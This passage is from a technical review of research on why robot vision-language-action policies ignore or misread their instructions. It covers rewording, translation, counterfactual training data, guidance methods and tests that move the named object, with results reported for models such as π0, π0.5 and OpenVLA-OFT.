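Zhou and colleagues also tried joining two instructions. The policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked it to do both in turn. It may not have matched the longer instruction to any behaviour it had learned. The stove with a bowl on it may also have looked too unlike the scenes in which the policy was trained to turn the stove on.

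### Rewording

Fei and colleagues used language models to rewrite LIBERO's instructions in three ways. The first adds irrelevant context, such as "before turning on the burner". The second replaces names with descriptions, so that a plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food". The third makes the request less direct, as in "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove".

Changing the instruction lowered the performance of ten policies by 14 to 50 percentage points, and by 25 on average. Of the seven kinds of change the study tested, which included lighting and camera position, only new backgrounds lowered performance less. The study concludes, partly from the empty-instruction test, that policies tend to ignore language completely.

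That conclusion is too strong. Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 15.6 points and π0's by 33.2. In Fang and colleagues' test, deleting the instruction lowered the same two models' scores by 28.0 and 75.7 points. By this rough comparison, rewording lowered scores about half as much as deletion did.

Fei and colleagues also think the policies are unlikely to be matching keywords, because rewriting the keywords barely hurt OpenVLA-OFT. But that result is an average over four suites, and the policy doesn't need keywords in three of them, so it is weak evidence against keyword matching.

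On the final version of the benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT scored 79.5% with reworded instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* also tested a version trained on all four suites, which scored 81.0%. Further training on varied scenes and instructions raised that to 85.8%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, a newer VLA, scored 83.9%, but cautions that this score doesn't show that the model understands all language variations.

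Typos can lower a policy's score more than paraphrases do. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), GR00T N1.7 scored between 61% and 62% at all three levels of paraphrasing, but its score fell from 61% to 42.5% as typos became more severe. Typos wouldn't affect a policy that ignored its instructions, so ignoring them can't fully explain the steady score under paraphrasing. One possible explanation is that the paraphrases kept the words the policy relied on.

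### When one word decides

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, searched for the smallest edits to an instruction that had the largest effects. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO and a version of π0 that other researchers had fine-tuned on real-robot demonstrations from BridgeData. The fine-tuning data also included reworded instructions, to make π0 less sensitive to phrasing. A language model proposed phrases that asked for the same thing but differed by one edit, and Watts and Cui ran each phrase in simulation, 50 times for π0.5 and 72 times for π0.

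| Policy | Phrase that works | Phrase that fails |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove": 100% | "switch on the hot plate": 2% |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove": 100% | "turn on the stove": 6% |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge": 69% | the same without "purple": 8% |

"Hot plate" might fail because it contains "plate", another common object in LIBERO, but that doesn't explain why "fire up" works and "turn on" doesn't. Some effects have nothing to do with meaning. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised π0's success by 44 points. Others depend on the task. Adding "purple" to the eggplant's description raised success by 61 points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another.

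The researchers searched for these extreme cases. They tested 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they estimate that about 21 would look significant by chance. On tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning data, 44% of the pairs differed significantly and by at least 18 points, too many for chance to explain most of them. On other LIBERO tasks, 5% did, which is about what chance would produce.

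Deliberately convoluted instructions also lowered π0.5's success rate more on practised tasks than on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. On practised tasks, the rate fell from 97% to 47%. On the others, π0.5 succeeded about half the time whether the wording was standard (52%), natural (50%) or convoluted (48%). Watts and Cui suggest that the policy attends to language only where it was trained to do so.

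They then estimated how much the best possible wording could improve performance. For each task, a VLM wrote 16 phrasings, the researchers scored them in simulation, and the VLM used the scores to write the next 16, for three rounds. They then retested the best phrasing, including on layouts they had not used to choose it.

With the standard wording, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks whose nouns didn't all appear in its training instructions, but the best phrases shrank the gap to 3 points. On the tasks outside π0.5's fine-tuning data, the best phrases raised success from 52% to 66%. The same policy could do more of the "new" tasks with different words, so many of the failures weren't due to a lack of skill.

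Ordinary users won't search for the right phrase, so Watts and Cui had the language model Claude turn 5,453 scored phrases into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate", never writing "dish", and changing "onto" to "on". Before the robot starts, a language model rewrites the user's instruction once according to these rules, without any change to the policy.

The realistic requests came from people aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each task and said how they would ask a child, an adult and a robot to do it. π0 succeeded on only 23% of these requests. With the rules, success rose by about five percentage points, a relative gain of 20–25%. Across all the sets of reworded instructions, the relative gain was 16–27%. For the natural requests written by a VLM, rewriting without the rules produced more than half of the gain.

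The rules raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on the LIBERO tasks used for fine-tuning but had no effect on other tasks. Changing "hot plate" or "burner" to "stove" raised success by 45 percentage points on the roughly nine test phrases that contained those words.

### Other languages

*When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages, including Spanish and Thai, and checked the translations using human readers and back-translation. The table shows the success rate in English and the average across the nine translations, next to Fang and colleagues' results without any text.

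| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, English | Other languages | No text | π0.5, English | Other languages | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 57.5% | 83.2% | 97.8% | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.4% | 86.9% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 72.5% | 56.6% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 97.6% | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| Long | 94.5% | 75.6% | 85.0% | 93.4% | 73.0% | 71.6% |

π0.5 did little better with an instruction in another language than with no instruction, except on Object. On Goal, neither π0.5 nor OpenVLA-OFT exceeded 17% in any of the nine languages. OpenVLA-OFT did worse with foreign text than with none on three suites, by 26 points on Spatial. The scene was usually enough to identify the task on those suites, so the unfamiliar words must have interfered with a policy that could manage without an instruction. This comparison draws on two studies, but their English scores agree to within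 about a point.

With Spanish instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.8% of trials on the Object suite but 11.2% on the Goal suite. Someone who tested only Object might wrongly conclude that the model understands Spanish.

*Beyond English* (2026) also found a clear gap for models trained mainly on English instructions. Dong and colleagues add that the difference inside the network between English and other languages is concentrated at certain moments of a task. This is consistent with, but doesn't prove, the earlier argument that the words matter mainly when the image doesn't determine the task.

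### Indifference and sensitivity in the same policy

Changing the instruction can have little effect on a policy in one scene and a large effect in another. The wording hardly matters when the scene alone determines the task. In LIBERO-Goal, however, the policy needs the instruction to identify the task, so one that has learned only a few exact phrases may fail on a synonym. This explains most of the results, but OpenVLA-OFT's drop in performance with foreign text on LIBERO-Spatial suggests that unfamiliar words can also disrupt a policy that doesn't need the instruction.

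| Result | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut | Separable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT does as well on Object without text | Fits | Doesn't fit | Possible, if it falls back on habit |
| About 10% on Goal without text or in another language | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| The gripper takes soup, or air, where the dressing used to be | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| "Do not" makes no difference | Fits | Fits | Possible, if only the object's name counts |
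| A synonym changes success by more than 90 points | Doesn't fit | Fits | Possible, if the synonym is unknown |

The instruction shortcut fits most rows, but these tests show only that the words act as a key for selecting a task. They don't show whether the arm then goes to a remembered place or finds the object with the camera.

Sensitivity to wording is poor evidence of understanding, because a policy that only looks up tasks by their labels would also respond to a changed label. The network that Jiang and colleagues trained takes a task number instead of language, and it would switch tasks if someone changed the number. A policy that understands its instructions should ignore synonyms and respond to changes of meaning. π0.5 did neither, since it behaved differently for "stove" and "hot plate" but the same for "do" and "do not".

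Reordering the words is a better test because it changes the goal but keeps the vocabulary the same. Jiang and colleagues tried this in SimplerEnv, where the usual task is to stack a green block on a yellow one. They asked for yellow on green, which appears in the training data almost as often. The success rates of two weaker policies dropped from 20.8% to 9.7% and from 25.3% to 16.0%. X-VLA fell only from 59.7% to 53.1%, and a policy called Dexbotic rose from 44.8% to 47.6%. Both of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

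If the simulator checked for yellow on green, X-VLA and Dexbotic were using word order to decide which block to move. Neither shortcut explains that well, because the blocks' positions varied. Jiang and colleagues treat a steady score as a good result, which makes sense only if the simulator checked for yellow on green. But they also write that the success check stayed fixed. If it still checked for green on yellow, the same scores would mean that both policies ignored the change in the instruction.

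## Retraining and guidance methods as experiments on the cause

There are three main explanations for why a policy neglects its instruction. The demonstrations may not require the policy to use the words, robot training may damage the language ability it inherited from the VLM, or that ability may survive but have little effect on the robot's movements. Most remedies target one of these causes, so trying a remedy also tests the explanation behind it. But a remedy can work without reversing the cause, so its success is imperfect evidence for that explanation.

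### New instructions for old recordings

If the training data cause instruction neglect, a policy should improve when it trains on several instructions for the same image, each paired with a different movement. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) created such data without recording anything new.

The method starts with recordings of mobile robots driving indoors and outdoors. A program cuts each recording into simple manoeuvres such as "turn left" or "go forward", and a small policy learns to carry out these commands. At the boundaries between manoeuvres, a VLM (Gemini 2.5 Pro) receives the image and proposes something else the robot could have done, such as "turn right at the orange table", along with the matching simple command. The small policy then generates eight steps of movement for that command, which become an alternative ending to the recording. This produced 86,000 alternative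 endings. The robots never drove these endings, so there are no images of what they would have seen.

Glossop and colleagues justify the method with the same quantity that limits the scene shortcut, the information that the instruction adds about the action. If c is the simple command, then

I(a; l | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | l, o)

If every recording goes straight down a corridor, H(c | o) is zero. If the method adds left and right turns and all three commands are equally common, H(c | o) rises to log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. The second term stays at zero as long as each instruction implies one command. The labels don't have to be perfect, and human judges rated only about 70% of the counterfactual ones as correct.

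The researchers then trained two otherwise identical VLAs, one with the alternative endings and one without. On 27 navigation tasks in real buildings and a park, training with the endings raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The VLA trained without them drove competently but largely ignored the instruction.

They also applied the method to the BridgeData recordings of a robot arm. The policy trained with counterfactual data and the standard one did about equally well when the table held no other plausible target. When it did, the policy with counterfactual data succeeded twice as often, while the standard one often wavered between two targets. This pattern is good evidence that the data matter, because extra training that simply made the arm more skilful should have helped in the first case too. The manipulation test was small, though, with six tasks and ten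 trials per task for each policy.

### Practising without images

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, removed the images from part of the training altogether. They began with a diagnosis. They trained an ordinary VLA on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target", then kept the instruction and changed the image in 100 cases:

| Image | Moved in the instructed direction |
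|---|---|
| The matching image | 98% |
| None | 63% |
| Another image from the same scene | 66% |
| An image from a recording of the opposite movement | 35% |

Guessing would give 50%, so when the image conflicted with the instruction, the policy moved in the wrong direction more often than the right one. The images in this data probably reveal the direction, since a gripper about to descend is in a different position from one about to rise. If so, the instruction added little information during training.

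As a remedy, Lin and colleagues cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short segments, described each movement in words, and trained a policy to produce the movement from the description and the robot's joint positions. Because the policy sees no images during this training, it can't learn to rely on the scene instead of the instruction. It could still learn a shortcut from the instruction, because a policy trained on "pick up the soup" without images can only memorize where the soup was. The descriptions reduce this risk by naming movements such as lifting, pressing or rotating instead of whole tasks.

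Pretraining on a mix of these segments and ordinary demonstrations raised average success from about 70% to 88% on the MetaWorld benchmark, from 93% to 96% on LIBERO and from 38% to 83% on a real robot, compared with no pretraining. The segments alone also helped more than ordinary demonstrations alone. But these are success rates on ordinary tasks, and most of LIBERO requires little understanding of language. The policy may have become better at moving without becoming much better at following instructions, so this is weaker evidence about the cause than the counterfactual labels.

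### A loss that rewards information about the instruction

Lian and colleagues left the data alone and changed the training objective. LangForce adds a reward for actions that reveal which instruction the robot received:

log [π(a | o, l) / p(a | o)] = log p(l | a, o) − log p(l | o)

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. Suppose the correct instruction has a probability of 10% given the image alone, and 80% given both the image and the action. The ratio is 8, so the reward is log₂(8) = 3 bits. At the soup table, where every demonstration has the same instruction, both probabilities are 100%, so the reward is always zero. The formula can therefore only strengthen a policy's use of information that the demonstrations contain.

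To compute this, the model uses 64 extra tokens, called action queries, that carry information to the action expert. Each token can draw only on what comes before it in the sequence. In one pass the queries come before the instruction and have access only to the images, and in the other they come after it. The total loss is

L = 0.7 · L(with instruction) + 0.3 · L(without instruction) − 0.1 · L(ratio)

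where the first two terms measure errors in the predicted movement. The robot uses only the pass with the instruction.

On SimplerEnv, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The action queries alone raised it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the new losses. In a real scene with four kinds of vegetable, success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 trials. With a block of an unfamiliar colour, it rose from 2 to 9 of 30. These results measure only task completion, so they don't distinguish choosing the wrong object from dropping the right one.

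It's also unclear whether the method works for the stated reason. The published loss takes its estimate of p(l | a, o) from the pass where the queries have access only to the images. Those queries can't contain information about the instruction that the images lack, so the term doesn't measure what the formula describes. The term does train the VLM to predict the instruction's text, which might help preserve its language ability. In the examples that Lian and colleagues show, their model could still solve the math problem that the ordinary VLA answered with gibberish.

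### Making the image a less convenient cue

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) tests whether policies use visual shortcuts because those shortcuts are easy to learn. The researchers reused the camera experiment of Xing and colleagues, in which each of two LIBERO tasks has its own camera angle during training. Either the angle or the instruction is enough to identify the task, so the training data favor neither. At test time, the researchers swapped the two tasks' camera angles.

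Policies built on different VLMs behaved very differently after training on the same demonstrations. π0 followed the camera angle in 99% of the swapped trials. SmolVLA never did, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of them. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's VLM with an older version, the policy followed the angle in 45% of trials. The data made the shortcut possible, but the choice of model influenced whether it appeared.

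Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual features. The classifier trains normally, but the method reverses its training signal before passing it to the visual part of the policy. The visual part therefore keeps changing in ways that make the classifier fail, while the instruction remains a stable cue to the task.

| Policy | Success on swapped pairs | Followed the camera angle | Success on trained pairs |
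|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the policy still followed the angle about 90% of the time, a difference the average hides. The researchers also chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by looking at success on swapped pairs, which probably makes the results look better than they should. Still, π0's change from 99% to 0% is far too large for that to explain.

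After training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the visual features, so scrubbing didn't delete the cue, and the policies could have kept using it. This supports the idea that policies learn to use whichever cue is easier. Reducing attention to the image evidently isn't enough, since a cruder method that penalizes the policy for attending to image tokens left π0 following the camera angle in 68% of swapped trials.

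The order of training also matters. Xu and colleagues trained their policy, *APT*, first without language, and scored its choice of object separately from its grasp. In the suite with the largest difference, *APT* followed the instruction in 82% of trials, compared with 62% for π0.5.

### Protecting the VLM, and changing where the instruction enters

If robot training destroys language ability, protecting the VLM should prevent instruction neglect. Knowledge insulation (2025), the best-known method of this kind, blocks the action expert's training signal from reaching the VLM and keeps training the VLM on images and text. Results have been mixed, and blocking the signal alone didn't help in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Gerigk and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, write that freezing the VLM doesn't generally help and can lower task performance without improving generalization to new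 language.

VLA-Adapter is a useful test case because it leaves its VLM, a Qwen model, almost unchanged. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested it on LIBERO-Para, which rewords the instructions of LIBERO-Goal and keeps everything else the same. Success fell from 98.2% to 46.8%. Keeping the VLM nearly intact therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will follow a paraphrased instruction.

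The researchers then looked for the point where the models' processing of the instruction goes wrong. They compared the movement predicted for a reworded instruction with the movements predicted for all ten original instructions in the same situation. SmolVLA's predicted movement was closest to the one for the correct task in 52% of cases, compared with 10% expected by chance, although the robot succeeded in only 4.5% of trials with reworded instructions. In VLA-Adapter, they ran the original and reworded instructions side by side. Just before the last block of the action network, they replaced one language feature in the reworded run with its counterpart from the original run, which raised success from 60% to 96%.

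Part of the problem was that Qwen processes the instruction together with a constantly changing image. When Yin and Zhang gave Qwen a fixed dummy image but still gave the rest of the policy the real one, success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%.

Their remedy uses a separate, frozen text encoder, T5, to process the instruction without any image. In VLA-Adapter, Qwen always receives the sentence "perform the task", and the action network learns from scratch to combine T5's output with the visual input. The training instructions include no paraphrases.

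| Policy | Original design | T5 added to the original design | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 46.8% | 47.3% | 70.9% |
| SmolVLA | 4.5% | 13.5% | 49.1% |
| π0.5 | 73.6% | – | 75.6% |

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered these results in *反击VLA中「L」无用论* (2026), with a headline that attributes gains of 20–40% to putting language in the right place. Adding T5 alone had little effect, so the policies needed more than a better language encoder. The right place also varies between models. SmolVLA improved substantially only when T5's output entered the VLM, where it could interact with the image before reaching the action expert.

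The new component, T5, hardly mattered for π0.5. Success stayed at 74.0% when T5 received the wrong instruction, but fell to 2.9% when π0.5's own VLM did. The two-point gain comes from a single training run, so it may have little to do with T5.

This is good evidence that the smaller models have usable language information that doesn't properly influence their movements. But LIBERO-Para tests only reworded instructions for the ten practised tasks, so the remedy could fix how the models recognise instructions without making the goal separable.

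### Guidance at run time

Guidance tests more directly whether a policy has ability that it doesn't use, because the policy's weights stay the same. Fang and colleagues developed Counterfactual Action Guidance, which computes each movement twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

Here a_cond is the movement predicted with the instruction, a_uncond is the movement predicted without it, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. With ω = 1, the policy behaves normally.

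Suppose the soup is 8 cm to the left of the gripper (−8) and the butter is 8 cm to the right (+8). Without an instruction, the policy moves to −8. When told to fetch the butter, it moves to −2, so the words have some effect but not enough. The difference is +6, and guidance gives

- ω = 1.5: −8 + 1.5 × 6 = +1
- ω = 3: −8 + 3 × 6 = +10

At ω = 1.5 the arm moves slightly towards the butter, and at ω = 3 it overshoots by 2 cm. Fang and colleagues saw the same trade-off, in which stronger guidance reduced the robot's tendency to do the old task but eventually made it clumsy. They chose 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. If the policy had moved to −8 both with and without the instruction, the difference would be zero and no value of ω would help.

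The prediction without an instruction can come from the same VLA with the text removed or from a separate model trained on images alone. The separate model worked better. The table shows its effect on LIBERO-CF, where the instruction differs from the task trained in the scene:

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% → 11.3% | 0.4% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 41.0% |
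| π0 | 28.8% → 37.3% | 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% → 46.3% | 13.2% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 36.2% |

The instruction clearly had some effect on π0.5 that the habit had masked. But guidance was much better at stopping the old task than at producing the requested one. It lowered π0.5's completion rate on the old task by 24.7 points and raised it on the requested task by only 8.5. OpenVLA-OFT lost almost half of its old-task successes and gained almost none on the requested task, so it probably had little hidden ability to follow the instruction that guidance could recover.

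On a real arm, guidance raised π0.5's grounding rate by an average of 9.4 points and its success rate by 17.2. The largest gain in success, 36.7 points, came in a scene where the robot had to put the same cup in different places. Each instruction had only ten trials, so the results for single scenes are rough.

Image generators that use guidance usually train a single model with the text randomly removed, so that it can predict with or without text. When Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 this way, its grounding rate on the spatial tasks fell from 39.3% to 9.5%, even with guidance, and it completed the old task in 86.5% of trials. This result fits the data explanation well, because removing the text trains the policy to choose the task from the scene. Xu and colleagues also trained without language, but only in a first stage that prepared the action expert.

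### Steering that also works without words

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, present a two-part method called Residual Semantic Steering. One part uses the same idea as Counterfactual Action Guidance but applies it to the score s that the policy gives each action:

s(a | o, ∅) + γ[s(a | o, l) − s(a | o, ∅)]

The symbol ∅ stands for an empty instruction, and γ is above 1. The other part trains the policy on paraphrases written by a VLM. The researchers tested the parts separately on π0:

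| Version of π0 | Normal instructions | Empty instruction | Reworded LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.2% | 25.2% | 45.1% |
| Steering | 90.7% | 63.4% | 49.3% |
| Paraphrases | 94.6% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Both | 93.4% | 69.7% | 65.5% |

With an empty instruction, success more than doubled, even though the two scores in the brackets are then identical and steering can't change anything. Something else about the steered model must have changed, perhaps during fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues also warn that a robot using their method may hesitate when told only to "do something", but π0's success in that condition rose from 26% to 63%.

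They report that the full method raises π0's average over nine conditions by almost 30 points. Six of those conditions delete some or all of the instruction's information. In those six, a policy succeeds by doing the scene's usual task when told little or nothing, so a policy with a stronger scene shortcut would also score higher. The conditions with reworded instructions are a better test, and the paraphrases produced nearly all of the gain on them.

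Steering alone didn't help with new tasks either. The researchers withheld two LIBERO-Goal tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning, then briefly trained the model on them. Average success was 49.7% without steering, 48.0% with steering alone, and 55.7% with paraphrases alone.

### Separating lost ability from unused ability

In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5, when fine-tuned on 80 to 100 demonstrations of one task, often gets stuck on that task's object or location. They call this lock-in. For instance, a robot trained only on "put right cup to box" keeps taking the right cup when told to take the left one.

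Their method, DeLock, has two parts. During fine-tuning, it penalizes the visual encoder for drifting away from its pretrained weights. At run time, it uses guidance, but with the practised instruction in place of an empty one, so it pushes the movement away from what the robot would do if told to perform the old task. Removing one part at a time helps to distinguish ability that fine-tuning destroyed from ability that the policy retained but didn't use. The table adds up successes with new instructions:

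| Version | New object (60 trials) | New location (60 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 55 | 38 |
| No guidance | 50 | 0 |
| No protection of the visual encoder | 18 | 0 |
| Visual encoder frozen, with guidance | 43 | 21 |

For new objects, protecting the visual encoder was nearly enough. In every version, the main weights of the language backbone stayed frozen and only small add-on modules changed, so damage to those weights can't explain the failures that occurred when the encoder was unprotected. The policy seems to have lost the visual features it needed to connect a word with an object, so "lost language ability" would be a slightly misleading description.

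For new locations, the protected policy always failed without guidance and succeeded in 38 of 60 trials with it. Information about the new location must have survived in the network, because guidance adds none. However, these tasks have only two locations, such as a left cup and a right cup, so pushing the policy away from the practised location also pushes it towards the new one. Replacing the new instruction with an unrelated sentence would have been a useful control.

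The study also compares narrow and broad fine-tuning on the same real-robot tasks. π0.5-DROID, a version fine-tuned on a large and varied dataset, succeeded in 36 of 40 trials on two tasks with new objects. The narrowly fine-tuned policy without visual protection succeeded in 9 of 40, even with guidance. This is strong evidence that narrow data contributes to the failures, though the two policies also differ in how many of their weights changed during fine-tuning. Even with broad fine-tuning data, π0.5-DROID took the left cup when told to in only 11 of 20 trials, about what random picking would achieve.

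### How much blame each explanation deserves

Fang and colleagues ran one experiment that changes both the data and the use of existing ability. In real scenes where π0.5 had 20 demonstrations of one task, they added zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task and tested the policy with and without guidance. The totals cover four alternative tasks:

| Demonstrations of each alternative | Without guidance | With guidance |
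|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations of the new task helped more than guidance alone, even though the old task still had ten times as many. Without demonstrations, guidance helped on only one of the four tasks, and the robot never succeeded on the other three with or without it. The extra demonstrations may also have taught the robot some skill, but the movements were mostly familiar, such as picking up an identical cup from another position.

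The training data are therefore the main cause of instruction neglect. Counterfactual labels and a few extra demonstrations produced large gains without any change to the model, and the gains from the labels appeared in scenes that allowed more than one task. Gerigk and colleagues found that models trained on the same demonstrations differed widely, so the data aren't the only cause. They also note that larger systems such as π0.7 change the data, the model and the training together, so the success of those systems can't show which change was responsible.

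The second explanation is that policies make poor use of abilities they still have. The feature swap in VLA-Adapter and DeLock's results with new locations are hard to explain otherwise. In *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026), four policies completed more tasks when they had help reaching for the object and carrying it, with no change to their weights. They evidently retained some skill that their own choice of movement had kept them from using. But even with guidance, π0.5 failed at 78% of the requested tasks on LIBERO-CF, so unused ability can't be the main part of the problem there.

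Lost language ability is the least supported of the three explanations. Some VLAs do lose the ability to converse, but VLA-Adapter failed on paraphrases even though its VLM was almost intact, and the damage in the lock-in experiments was mainly visual.

Most of these remedies aim to increase the instruction's influence on the robot's actions, which helps only if that influence is correct. In a policy with an instruction shortcut, the word "butter" is also associated with the place where the butter used to be, so stronger guidance could send the arm there more reliably. Zhang and colleagues found such associations in the pathway through which π0.5's action expert receives the instruction, and they designed Pathway-Separated Guidance to address them.

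## Tests that move the named object

A robot may change course when its instruction changes and still be going to a remembered place. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe this possibility and its opposite as two idealized policies:

- Grounded: π(a | o, l) = π(a | g(o, r(l)))
- Lookup: π(a | o, l) = π(a | k(l))

In the first policy, r(l) is the object the instruction refers to, and g locates it in the current observation o. In the second, k(l) is the training instruction most similar to l, and the policy repeats the movement it learned for that instruction. The two policies produce different movements once someone moves the object.

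### Swapping two objects

LIBERO-PRO's Position test keeps the instruction but rearranges the scene, for instance by swapping the requested object with another. An arm that goes to the usual place then finds the wrong object. On the Goal suite, Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of 0% for both OpenVLA and π0 and 38% for π0.5. The π0.5 results varied sharply between tasks. The model put the cream cheese in the bowl in 98% of trials but never succeeded in putting the bowl on the plate.

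In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 500 trials per suite. They also recorded where the gripper first closed, or first made contact in tasks without a grasp, and counted a reach if this was on the requested object. Each table cell gives the share of trials with a reach, then the share in which the robot completed the task. TurboVLA is a small model built for speed.

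| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 85.4% / 27.6% | 0.2% / 0.6% | 29.6% / 0.0% |
| TurboVLA | 71.2% / 16.2% | 0.8% / 0.2% | 31.6% / 1.0% |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 24.8% / 0.0% |
| π0-FAST | 90.0% / 29.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 48.6% / 4.6% |
| π0 | 90.0% / 8.4% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 22.8% / 14.0% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% / 45.2% | 22.0% / 16.6% | 75.8% / 33.2% |

Object is the clearest of the three suites. In Spatial and Goal, the swap can move the destination instead of the object, which would explain why SmolVLA reached the right bowl in 88.8% of Spatial trials but completed no tasks. Six of the twenty Spatial and Goal tasks were never completed by any method Zhang and colleagues tried, so some failures in those suites may have little to do with memory.

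Chen and colleagues measured nearly the same success rates for π0.5, and between 0% and 2.2% for GR00T N1.7. They also describe a fault in LIBERO-PRO that changes how we should read its other scores. The Task test is meant to ask for a new task, but the released code took the instruction from a file name and gave the policy the original instruction. The success check still tested for the new task, so a policy that followed its instruction would have failed. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault.

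The near-zero Task scores described earlier are therefore poor evidence that policies memorize. With the correct instructions, π0.5 succeeded in 53.0% of Task trials on Spatial, 11.0% on Object, 21.2% on Goal and 17.0% on Long, still far below the roughly 92–98% it scored on the original tasks. The fault could also explain why gibberish made no difference in Zhou and colleagues' demonstration, if they ran it through the same code. The fault doesn't affect the Position test, where the instruction stays the same.

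Newer policies still have trouble with moved objects. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 averaged 93.3% with reworded instructions but 60.7% in the category that includes moved objects, moved destinations and blocked paths. MolmoAct2, the best of 17 policies in that category, averaged 63.8%.

### Which place the arm chooses

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test to tell the two shortcuts apart. In five LIBERO-Object scenes, they left the objects in place but asked for a different one. They chose requests for which the two shortcuts and the requested object would each lead the gripper to a different place. The table shows where the gripper first closed.

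| Policy | Trials | Place of the scene's usual target | Old place of the requested object | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three policies respond to the scene, while the π models respond to the instruction but go to the wrong place. π0's arm almost always changed direction, but it never went to the requested object, so a test that checked only for a change in direction would wrongly score it as nearly perfect.

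When the researchers moved the object but kept the instruction the same, π0.5 went to the object's old position in 121 of 200 trials and reached the object in 42. The other five policies closed the gripper at the old position in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object.

The memory behind these results may be quite coarse. Each training target in LIBERO-Object stands at one of only two locations, so a policy only has to recall which of the two goes with the instruction. Some of the 42 reaches are also suspect, because in two of the five tasks the swap puts the requested object at the other location, where a policy could find it by recalling the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter count that leaves out reaches in those two tasks, which reduces the 42 to 28.

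### How far the object moves

In LIBERO-Goal, Zhang and colleagues moved a bowl, a pack of cream cheese and a wine bottle to six new positions each and left the old places empty. With ten trials per position, the policies reached the object this often:

| Policy | Moved less than 20 cm | 20–30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 2.5% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
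| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |

Distance is only part of the explanation, because the three groups contain different mixtures of objects. π0.5 reached the wine bottle in seven of ten trials at one position 41.5 cm from its old place, but never reached the cream cheese when it was moved 26.9 cm.

A test that moves objects only slightly would wrongly suggest that π0-FAST searches for the object named in the instruction. Chen and colleagues ran three tests on π0.5 that suggest what happens instead. When they shifted the requested object by 10 cm, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 trials. When they swapped it with another object, the robot went to the requested one in only 3 of 30. In the third test, they made the swap and then shifted the wrong object, which now stood near the requested object's usual place, by 10 cm. The robot tracked the wrong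 object and picked it up in all nine trials. The policy was using its cameras to guide the hand, but not to decide which object to pick up.

### Whether π0.5 has located the object

A policy that returns to an object's old position might have failed to locate the object, or it might have located the object but not used the new position to choose its actions. Zhang and colleagues first measured the attention from the tokens of an object's name to each patch of the main camera's image.

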